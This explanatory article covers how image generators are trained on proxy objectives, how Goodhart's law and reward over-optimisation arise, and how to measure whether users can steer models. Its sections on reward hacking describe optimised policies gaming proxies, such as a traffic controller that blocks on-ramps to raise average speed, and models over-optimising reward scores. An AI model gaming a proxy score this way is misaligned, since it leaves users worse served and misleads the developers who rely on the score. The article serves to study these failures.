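# The gap between what image generators are trained for and what their users need

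## What image generators are trained to do and what users want from them

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many can also edit a picture that the user supplies. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), by Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, reports that Google's Nano Banana models had produced more than 50 billion images by May 2026.

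Their study also used software to sort 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot, all from early 2026, by what people wanted the pictures for. There were five categories: social and viral pictures, brand and marketing material, product pictures for online shops, architecture and interiors, and educational or technical material such as worksheets, class posters and physics diagrams. To protect privacy, no researcher saw any images or prompts, so the study records what people asked for but not whether the results were useful to them. In the social conversations, users discarded the picture and ran nearly the same prompt again about twice as often as they asked for a small change. This is a hint that the first attempt often fell short, though some users may have wanted more versions to choose from.

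A picture can serve one purpose well and another badly. Soft evening light may help sell a handbag but make a wiring diagram illegible. Yet a generator's basic training objective, the quantity its developer adjusts the model's parameters to improve, does not account for what a picture will be used for.

### How noise becomes a picture

Most generators with published designs are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. The developer blends existing pictures with random noise and trains a neural network to predict how each blend must change to become a clean picture again. The trained network can then generate a picture from noise alone.

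Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, write out the recipe for Qwen-Image-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Let $x_0$ be a training picture, written as a long list of numbers, and let $\epsilon$ be a list of the same length filled with random draws from a bell curve. A number $t$ between 0 and 1 sets the blend:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the clean picture and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. In between, it moves along a straight line with constant velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. The network has to estimate that velocity from the blend, and the loss is its squared error:

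$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,c),\,\epsilon}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2$$

- $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes.
- $v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ is the network's estimate of the velocity.
- $c$ is the caption of the training picture, turned into numbers.
- $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squared differences over the whole list.
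- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random values of $t$, over captioned pictures from the training collection, and over random noise.

For a picture with a single pixel of brightness 0.8, a noise draw of −0.4, and $t = 0.5$, the blend is 0.2 and the true velocity is −1.2. If the network estimates −1.0, the loss is the squared error, $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the next estimate closer to −1.2.

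To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise at $t=1$ and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the estimated velocity until $t$ reaches 0. Qwen-Image-2.0 normally takes about 40 steps. The program works on a compressed code for the picture, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

A blend that is mostly noise could have come from many different pictures, and nothing in it reveals which. Under squared error, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is then the mean of all the velocities that fit:

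$$v^*(x,t,c) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\epsilon - x_0 \mid x_t = x,\ c\,]$$

*Better Source, Better Flow* (2026) gives this average in an equivalent form and points out that the velocities being averaged can conflict. A network can still learn the average by training on one picture at a time. Lipman and colleagues proved in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) that the one-picture loss has the same gradients as a loss that targets the averaged velocity directly. A network that had learned the average perfectly would turn noise into pictures statistically like those in the collection with the same caption, with each kind appearing about as often as it does among them.

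No term in the loss represents the user. The picture $x_0$ already exists, $\epsilon$ and $t$ are random numbers, and $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. The user's prompt takes the place of $c$ when the finished model is in use, but during training $c$ is a description of $x_0$, usually written after the picture was made. No one with a task to do asked for $x_0$, and no term records what anybody would use it for. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the objective "does not directly capture the human preference", and it is even further from capturing the user's purpose.

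### Captions, prompts and guidance

Software writes most of the captions used in training. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to describe each picture's objects, their relations, the surroundings and any visible text. For the next version, the Qwen team added a caption format for flowcharts and diagrams that sets out entities and relations explicitly (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). Training on pictures paired with these captions makes the network's output depend on the text it is given.

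People seldom write prompts the way captioning software describes pictures. According to *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, training captions are long and full of visual detail, while real prompts are short, ambiguous and sometimes little more than a mood. Krea, which makes image tools for designers, and the Qwen team both use a language model to rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image generator. The Qwen team trained theirs by taking detailed descriptions of pictures, removing details such as lighting, layout and background, and teaching the rewriter to restore them. Both teams then trained their rewriters further using scores for the resulting images and for fidelity to the request. The rewriter's additions may match what the user had in mind, but they start as a guess based on what similar pictures usually contain. If the guess is wrong and the user cannot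 correct it, she loses value that the model could have given her, a loss known as the steerability gap.

Even a well-worded prompt can have too weak an effect on the picture, so generators amplify it. Ho and Salimans set out the usual method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training the developer blanks out some of the captions (one in ten, for Qwen-Image-2.0), and a single network thereby learns to make estimates both with a caption and without one. In the notation used above, the program then replaces the plain estimate at each step with

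$$\tilde v = v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\,\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the blank caption, the bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and $w$ is the guidance weight. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect. At $w=1$ the formula returns the ordinary captioned estimate, and above 1 it pushes the picture further toward the prompt and away from what the network would draw without one. *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted guidance.

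Guided pictures generally look better and fit their prompts more closely, but they no longer follow the training distribution exactly. Guidance also works only on the words in the prompt, so if a prompt for a science diagram leaves out an important fact, raising $w$ gives that fact no extra weight.

### The order of training

Developers apply the squared-error loss first and for the most steps. Qwen-Image-2.0 had 700,000 steps of pretraining on small images and another 250,000 at rising resolution. It then had about 10,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on strictly filtered pictures, partly picked by hand for their looks.

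Fine-tuning of this kind usually keeps the same loss but changes the training pictures, and the developer's taste guides the choice of pictures. For the first Qwen-Image, the fine-tuning pictures had to be clear, rich in detail, bright and photorealistic. These requirements suit portraits, but photorealism is more likely to make a diagram worse. Lee and colleagues object to automatic quality filters for a similar reason, since a filter may discard a deliberately blurred photograph. In pretraining, they use such filters only to remove extremely poor images, although they too fine-tune on a small set chosen for beauty.

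Preference training comes next. Annotators mark the best and worst of several pictures made from the same prompt, and a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) shifts the model towards the best and away from the worst. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of pictures for each prompt, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the above-average pictures more likely. The scoring program is often a preference reward model, which predicts from past human judgements what people will like.

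This order is common but not fixed. The first Qwen-Image followed it, and *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages in the same order for Ovis-Image, a model from another laboratory. Krea inserts a "midtraining" stage before fine-tuning, and the Qwen team's account of version 2.0 goes from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning without a DPO stage. Researchers use "base model" for the generator before it is trained against a reward, and "post-training" for training after the main run.

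Post-training does bring people's judgement into the process. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.0 with rewards that included agreement with the prompt, aesthetics and, for portraits, facial attractiveness. Its rating in a public arena, where visitors vote between pictures from rival models, rose by 78 points to 1193. But paid annotators compare pictures they have no use for, and even arena visitors vote on what they see before they have used the picture.

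### Whose purpose counts

In the study of delegated work, the principal is the person an agent or system acts for. For an image generator, that is normally the user. User value is how well an output serves the user's purpose in requesting it. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a developer optimises or reports in place of user value. Examples include likeness to existing pictures, agreement with the prompt and predicted popularity.

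Developers have good reason to train image generators on proxy measures such as squared error. They can't observe during training what hundreds of millions of future users will want, but a computer can calculate the squared error for any captioned picture. The risk is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

A picture's value to a user also depends on more than the prompt. A teacher and a set designer who needs a backdrop for a classroom scene might type the same words, and so supply the same $c$ and draw from the same range of pictures. But the best picture for one could be wrong for the other.

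An image generator can do what its user wants and still work against the people who see the image. A shopkeeper who orders a product picture wants sales, while the shopper wants to know what the product looks like. Tucker-Ray and colleagues cite one project that trained image generation to raise click-through rates in online shops, where clicks can benefit the seller even when the picture makes the product look better than it is. They also cite an analysis of roughly 1,300 web components made by language models, which found that more than half contained at least one deceptive design element.

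The company that runs the model has its own interests. It pays for the computing, competes for places on leaderboards, and may refuse some requests. It also has to choose defaults for a very mixed public. Lee and colleagues argue that the industry's pursuit of reliability has pushed many systems towards a narrow set of "default aesthetics". This suits a customer who wants one polished picture quickly but frustrates a designer who wants to explore. Krea has a commercial interest in this complaint because it sells a tool for exploring, but the two customers' needs do conflict.

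### A water-cycle diagram for ten-year-olds

Suppose a teacher asks for a diagram of the water cycle that ten-year-olds can learn from. She is the user and the principal, and her pupils are the viewers. Their interests largely coincide because she wants the pupils to learn. The request is ordinary. *MMMG* (2025), a test of how well image models convey knowledge, includes a preschool-level prompt for an educational diagram of how heat drives the water cycle.

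The content is not in dispute. Water sits in the atmosphere, on the ground and beneath it, and it moves between these places both naturally and through human activity, as the US Geological Survey explains in the text of its own diagram. There are still several ways to get the picture wrong:

- It could look just like a textbook plate, with vapour rising only from the sea, and leave the class thinking that puddles and soil give off none.
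- It could contain every item the teacher named, from sun and sea to cloud, rain and river, with the arrow marked "evaporation" pointing down from the cloud.
- It could win a beauty vote with a glowing mountain valley in which the rain never finds its way back to the sea.

A generator could make the textbook error without malfunctioning. Textbook diagrams often show evaporation only over a large body of water, and Beyond Penguins, an Ohio State University site for science teachers, warns that the missing arrows may lead children to think water evaporates nowhere else. TEKS Guide, a Texas curriculum site, traces the same misconception to pictures in books, on posters and online. Training collections are full of such pictures, and a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the omission.

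Tests show that image generators have trouble with arrows. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tested nine models on 1,300 illustrations from natural-science papers, checking each requested element separately. OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which followed prompts best overall, was better at including the requested parts than at connecting them correctly. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on visual elements, which had to be present in the right number and roughly the right place, and 0.57 on the relations between them, which had to be of the right type and run in the right direction. These scores can't be used to predict how often the teacher's arrows would come out backwards, because research figures are harder than school diagrams, the two scores follow somewhat different rules, and OpenAI has since released a newer model.

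A scoring program, like a voter, can miss such errors when an image looks good. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built on 500 real scientific diagrams, addresses this by converting each generated diagram back into a graph of components and directed links. It checks the graph because scoring the diagram as an image can reward a plausible appearance even when the structure is wrong. The teacher can test more directly by asking a child, after the lesson, where the water in a puddle goes when it dries up.

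## How a stand-in goal comes apart from the real one

The teacher can check her diagram by asking a child about a puddle, but a developer with millions of pictures to compare has to rely on a score that a computer can calculate. On ordinary pictures the score may track user value quite well, which is usually why the developer chose it. Goodhart's law applies once the developer starts to select pictures by the score, or to train a model to raise it.

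Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of this collapse, which often occur together.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the score. Suppose a program rates diagrams for legibility, and its scores are sometimes a little too high and sometimes a little too low. The top-scoring diagram in a large batch is probably quite legible, but it tends to be less legible than its score suggests, because an error in its favour probably helped it come top. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it also seems the easiest form to deal with, because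 anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can use Bayes' rule to adjust high scores downward. Lowering every score by the same proportion makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't change which diagram ranks first.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces pictures unlike any used to check the score. Annotators comparing ordinary snapshots might usually choose the sharper one. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that sharper is better and be right about nearly every snapshot, while a generator trained against it might draw faces with every pore sharply visible. In this case, the reward model has assumed that a relationship stays linear outside the range of its data, when it doesn't. The relationship can also change abruptly at some boundary, or the measuring instrument can fail there. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind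 exceeds their design limits. Similarly, a program that counts objects in pictures might be accurate up to a dozen but unreliable above that.

A score can also track value without influencing it, so raising the score may not raise the value. This is called causal Goodhart. Careful illustrators tend to label a diagram fully and get its arrows right, so in an archive of textbook plates the number of labels may be a good guide to accuracy. Both come from the illustrator's care, so a developer who trains a generator to add labels will get more labels, but the arrows may be as wrong as before.

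Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. Suppose an online marketplace keeps only the product photographs that an aesthetic scorer rates highly, and the scorer overrates golden light. A dishonest seller with a scratched product can submit a batch in which half the photographs show the scratch in plain light and the other half hide it and use golden light. The batch as a whole looks honest, but the marketplace keeps the photographs that hide the scratch. Incentives can have a similar effect. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

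Picking the highest-scoring image from a finished batch is enough for the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law to occur. Training changes how the model generates images, so the causal form can occur as well.

### The best of a hundred pictures

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Let a generator make 100 pictures for one prompt, and let a program give each of them a score

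$$S = V + X$$

where $V$ is the picture's value to the user and $X$ is the program's error. Assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A picture taken at random then has an expected value of 0, and one unit is the ordinary spread of value among the generator's pictures.

Variances of independent quantities add up, so $S$ has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. The best-scoring picture therefore has an expected score of $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.55$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of a score is value. With both means at zero, it is

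$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

Value and error vary equally here, so each accounts for half of the score, and the winning picture has an expected value of about 1.77.

The picture's score is twice its real value to the user, but that value is still far higher than a random picture's. A perfect scorer would have picked one worth 2.51 on average, so the noisy scorer achieves about 71 per cent of the possible gain. Both score and value keep rising as batches get larger. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error can never make value fall as the score rises, so a real decline must have another cause.

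### Errors with a heavy tail

Normal errors are seldom extreme, so this example adds a rare fault to the scoring program. One picture in a thousand, whatever its value, contains a pattern that gets an enormous bonus, and the bonuses differ from one another by far more than ordinary scores do. If a batch contains no such picture, the winner's expected value is the same as before. If it contains any, the picture with the largest bonus wins, and its expected value is 0. A batch of $n$ pictures contains none with probability $0.999^n$, which gives the last column below.

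| Pictures in the batch | Winner's score, no fault | Winner's value, no fault | Winner's value, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The fault does so little harm when selecting from 100 pictures that a developer might never notice it. But selecting the highest-scoring picture from 10,000 has no benefit, even though the winning score is higher than ever.

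Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows. Take all the outputs that score above a threshold $t$, and let $t$ rise. If the error is independent of value and has a heavy tail, and the tail of value is sufficiently lighter, then

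$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[\,V \mid V + X \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

so the outputs above the threshold end up no better on average than outputs taken at random. The reason is that a very high total can arise in different ways. With normal errors, the likeliest way is a fairly large value together with a fairly large error. With heavy-tailed errors, it is a single freak error, and freak errors are as common among poor pictures as among good ones. When the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the result reverses, and the expected value above the threshold grows without bound.

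That more hopeful result depends on the error being independent of value. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that rates very good and very bad outputs correctly but makes normally distributed errors, averaging zero, on middling ones. If an image scorer had errors like these, nearly all the highest scores would go to middling pictures with large positive errors, and beyond a certain point stricter selection would give the user almost no further benefit.

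They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models for text. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 chatbot-written passages looked roughly normal. A separate search for passages with extremely high scores found only modest scores. This is mildly reassuring about the two models, but the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts, and scorers for images may behave differently.

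A common safeguard is to penalise a model during training for its KL divergence from the base model, a measure of how much the two models' output distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence by very rarely producing outputs with extremely high scores.

In these limiting cases, a user gets the equivalent of a random picture, but optimising a proxy can also give her something worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which applies.

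### What the score leaves out

A score can also do harm by ignoring something the user cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a machine whose objective covers only $J$ of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. The machine improves its objective for as long as it can. If it settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that its objective covers.

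Their example is a feed of recommended posts, with total value equal to the sum of four attributes and a budget that caps the sum of their squares at 100. The same arithmetic can describe a diagram. Let the attributes be attractiveness, agreement with the prompt, correct arrows and legibility, and let the score be the sum of attractiveness and agreement. Suppose a generator starts with 1 for each of the scored attributes and 7 for each of the others:

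| Stage | Attractiveness, agreement | Arrows, legibility | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best diagram | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Training helps the user at first, because the generator had neglected how images look and how well they match the prompt. Past the midpoint, each further gain in score does her more harm than good, and by the end the generator serves her worse than it did before training.

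The loss stops there because no attribute in this version can fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases with a lower floor, where optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every fixed, continuous objective that increases with the attributes it covers, and for every method of optimising it to the limit. The theorem also requires that if the world changes far enough in any direction, the resulting state is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns or becomes harder and harder to increase.

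These assumptions only partly fit pictures. Space on a page and a ten-year-old's attention are both limited, and decoration can crowd out labels. But an arrow uses the same ink whichever way it points, so making it correct need not make the picture less beautiful. The theorem gives no reason to expect a loss here, though optimising for a beauty score wouldn't correct the arrow either. The theorem also describes optimisation carried to its limit, which a short training run may never approach.

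The outlook improves if the person can replace the objective periodically. She names the attributes that currently matter most to her, the machine improves them a little, and she reassesses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round leaves her better off if the steps are small and the machine reduces the omitted attributes only as much as improving the named ones requires. If the machine may reduce them more than that, her safest choice against the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

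### Can a proxy be unhackable?

A developer might hope for a score that differs from user value but never leads training astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a score exists. They work with policies, rules that set the probability of each action. A generator's policy sets the probability of each picture for each prompt. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

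$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that changing from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The original example is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal worth. Similarly, a diagram's labels, arrows and title might each be worth 1 to a teacher. A score that counts only labels is hackable, because a diagram with only labels outscores one with arrows and a title, even though the second diagram is worth twice as much to her. A score that counts labels and arrows but not the title is safe if each generator always makes the same diagram, because no diagram can outscore one that is worth more.

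However, this guarantee fails for image generators because their outputs are random. One generator might always supply labels and nothing else, while another always supplies a title and adds labels nine times out of ten. The first has the higher average score, 1 against 0.9, but the second is worth more to the teacher, 1.9 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general obstacle. If policies can vary continuously, an unhackable proxy must rank all of them as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is easiest to follow when policies can be freely mixed, so that the best policy can be combined with the worst in any proportion. For any policy $\pi$, one of these mixtures equals it in true reward and one equals it in proxy reward. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them does better than $\pi$ on one reward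 and worse on the other, so the rewards are hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, the two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means both rewards rank the policies the same way. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't remove the obstacle.

For a finite list of policies, there is usually a safe proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any list with at least two distinct policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition. If each policy is represented by a point that records how often it leads to each outcome, the points must not all lie on one line. When they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order or its reverse, or treat them all alike. A developer choosing among ten finished models has a finite list, but one gradually adjusting a model's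 parameters does not. Even with a finite list, the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the developer would have to know the true reward to recognise it.

Under this strict definition, two policies count as evidence of hackability even if no training run would ever lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice.

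### A definition based on the starting point

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability too demanding to be useful, so they define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which for an image generator would be the base model. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This rules out absurd choices, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, a post-trained generator that has become slightly more useful has not hacked its reward, even if training on a better proxy would have made it much more useful. Many researchers use the term more broadly, for any increase in a proxy score that brings no improvement on the real goal.

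In one experiment, a program controlled a few cars in simulated highway traffic. The goal was short commutes, and the proxy was average speed, which is correlated with short commutes when people drive normally. The program learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. The true reward also fell below the base policy's level in the four other settings tested. In one of these, a chatbot was trained against a small reward model while a larger one supplied the true reward, which dropped from 16.37 to 9.16.

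Even a strong correlation on the base model's outputs does not prevent this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible outputs, which can stand for three responses to the teacher's prompt:

| Output | Share of base outputs | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagram | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Vague diagram | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
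| Glowing valley | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability over the base model's outputs, because the valley is so rare among them. A model trained to maximise the proxy would draw only valleys, and average acceptability would drop from 0.74 to 0.40. Milder selection, such as picking the best-scoring of five outputs, raises expected acceptability to 0.84, since a batch of five usually contains a correct diagram and no valley. Expected acceptability falls to 0.73 with 20 outputs, slightly worse than with no selection, and to 0.47 with 100.

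### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against one of the small reward models and scored its outputs with the large one. They called this score the gold reward.

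They tried two methods: reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. For both, the researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the initial model, which for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The best of 100 comes to about 3.6, and the best of 60,000 to about 10. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

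$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ how fast that benefit erodes, and both take different values for the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. At greater distances, both formulas give a model worse than the initial one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using batches of up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results at 60,000.

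A given value of $d$ represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same gain, but it also reached a higher peak. Larger reward models and more training data helped, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

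Gao and colleagues link regressional Goodhart to $\alpha$, because random error makes the real gain smaller than the proxy's without reversing it. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length when the answers are already too long. An image scorer that had learned to reward fine detail could fail in the same way. Because the gold reward itself came from a model, their experiment could not detect any difference between that model's scores and what people want.

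*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports declines for DPO and two similar methods, which use no separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of best-of-$n$ on a set of maths problems rises with $n$ and then falls. Image generators trained against a score can also over-optimise it.

The true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on how selection works, it changes direction at most once, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case of a flawed score that does no harm. If a program rates every picture exactly one point too high, it still ranks them perfectly, so picking the highest-rated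 of any number of pictures causes no systematic decline. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the pictures that optimisation makes more common.

### How long a proxy keeps helping

In the calculation with the rare fault, selection was still beneficial at 1,000 pictures, so a proxy need not fail early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar point about far more capable agents. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a poorly specified proxy causes a catastrophe. But for any amount of information about the true goal, however small, some proxy carrying that much leaves things better than before if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is statistically optimal by one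 common measure, how often its output beats a competing one. It remains open to reward hacking when $n$ is badly chosen.

More preference data can postpone the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward, $\Delta$, in a simplified model where rewards are normally distributed:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

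- $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible outputs.
- $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows.
- $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.
- $p$ is the share of possible outputs that suit a given prompt.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is small, the model has too little freedom to use the information in the comparisons. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, the comparisons contain too little information for further gains, and more optimisation may exploit errors in the reward model.

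Aouad and colleagues used language models to test how the peak true reward depends on the amount of data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and smaller ones were trained on $M$ of its comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The researchers picked the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true reward at any batch size. This peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases only from 2.5 to 3.6 when there are 500 times as many comparisons. The experiment clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest reward model it could not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The law has yet to be tested with human preferences.

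This suggests that an image developer who collects many annotations could safely optimize a generator somewhat harder against a preference score, but it doesn't show when a particular generator will start to become less useful. The score keeps rising past that point, so the developer needs a separate measure of how well the pictures serve the people who asked for them.

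## How to test whether users get the image they want

To find out whether a generator serves its users, someone has to watch people try to get pictures from it. Even then, a disappointing picture could mean either that the model can't draw what the user wanted or that the user didn't find the words that would have produced it. Developers need to know which, because new training data might help with the first problem, while the second calls for a better interface.

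In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) used algebra to split the user's loss into these two parts, then measured how well people could steer ten image generators.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let $X$ be the set of all possible images and $S_m$ the set of images that model $m$ can make. A user with a particular purpose attaches a value $r(x)$ to each image $x$. She prompts the model for a while and ends up with one image, written $h(m,r)$. Let $r^*_X$ be the value of the best image in $X$, and $r^*_{S_m}$ the value of the best image in $S_m$. Her loss is the difference between the best conceivable image and the one she got. Adding and subtracting $r^*_{S_m}$ gives

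$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{\big(r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}\big)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\big(r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))\big)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Neither gap can be negative, because every image the model can make is a possible image, and the user's image is one the model can make.

Suppose the teacher's water-cycle diagram is scored out of 10 by how much her pupils learn from it. The best diagram the model could ever draw would score 8, but she gives up with one that scores 5. The producibility gap is 2 points and the steerability gap is 3. If the developer then trains the model to draw a perfect diagram, but the teacher's prompts still produce the same picture, she is no better off. The producibility gap has closed, but the steerability gap has grown from 3 points to 5.

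A developer can also close the steerability gap without helping anyone. A program that always returns the same drawing is perfectly steerable, since every user gets the best image it can make. Vafa and colleagues tried a milder version by restricting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to a few random seeds, the numbers that determine its starting noise. Users then came closer to their targets, but the model could no longer match pictures from other generators as closely.

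### Copying a picture the model has already made

Measuring the steerability gap directly would require knowing $r$, which is in the user's head, and finding the best image in $S_m$, which is far too large to search. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the user a goal. They generate an image $x_g$, show it to her, and ask her to recreate it by prompting the same model. The value of an attempt is then

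$$r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$$

where $d$ is how different the two images look to other people, and is zero when they are identical. The target came from the model, so it belongs to $S_m$. The best image the model can make is therefore worth 0, which is also the most that any image could be worth. That makes the producibility gap zero, and the whole loss, $d(x_g, h(m,r))$, is steerability gap. A photograph from elsewhere wouldn't allow this, because the model might be unable to reproduce it.

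The result still depends partly on chance, because most of these generators draw a different picture from the same prompt each time, and the participants did not know the seed behind the target. Even someone who guessed the original prompt word for word would probably have got a different picture. Letting people choose seeds in an extra survey did not bring them significantly closer, but with about 4 billion seeds available, nobody was likely to find the right one. A useful baseline would be the typical difference between two pictures made from the target's own prompt, since no choice of words can be expected to do much better.

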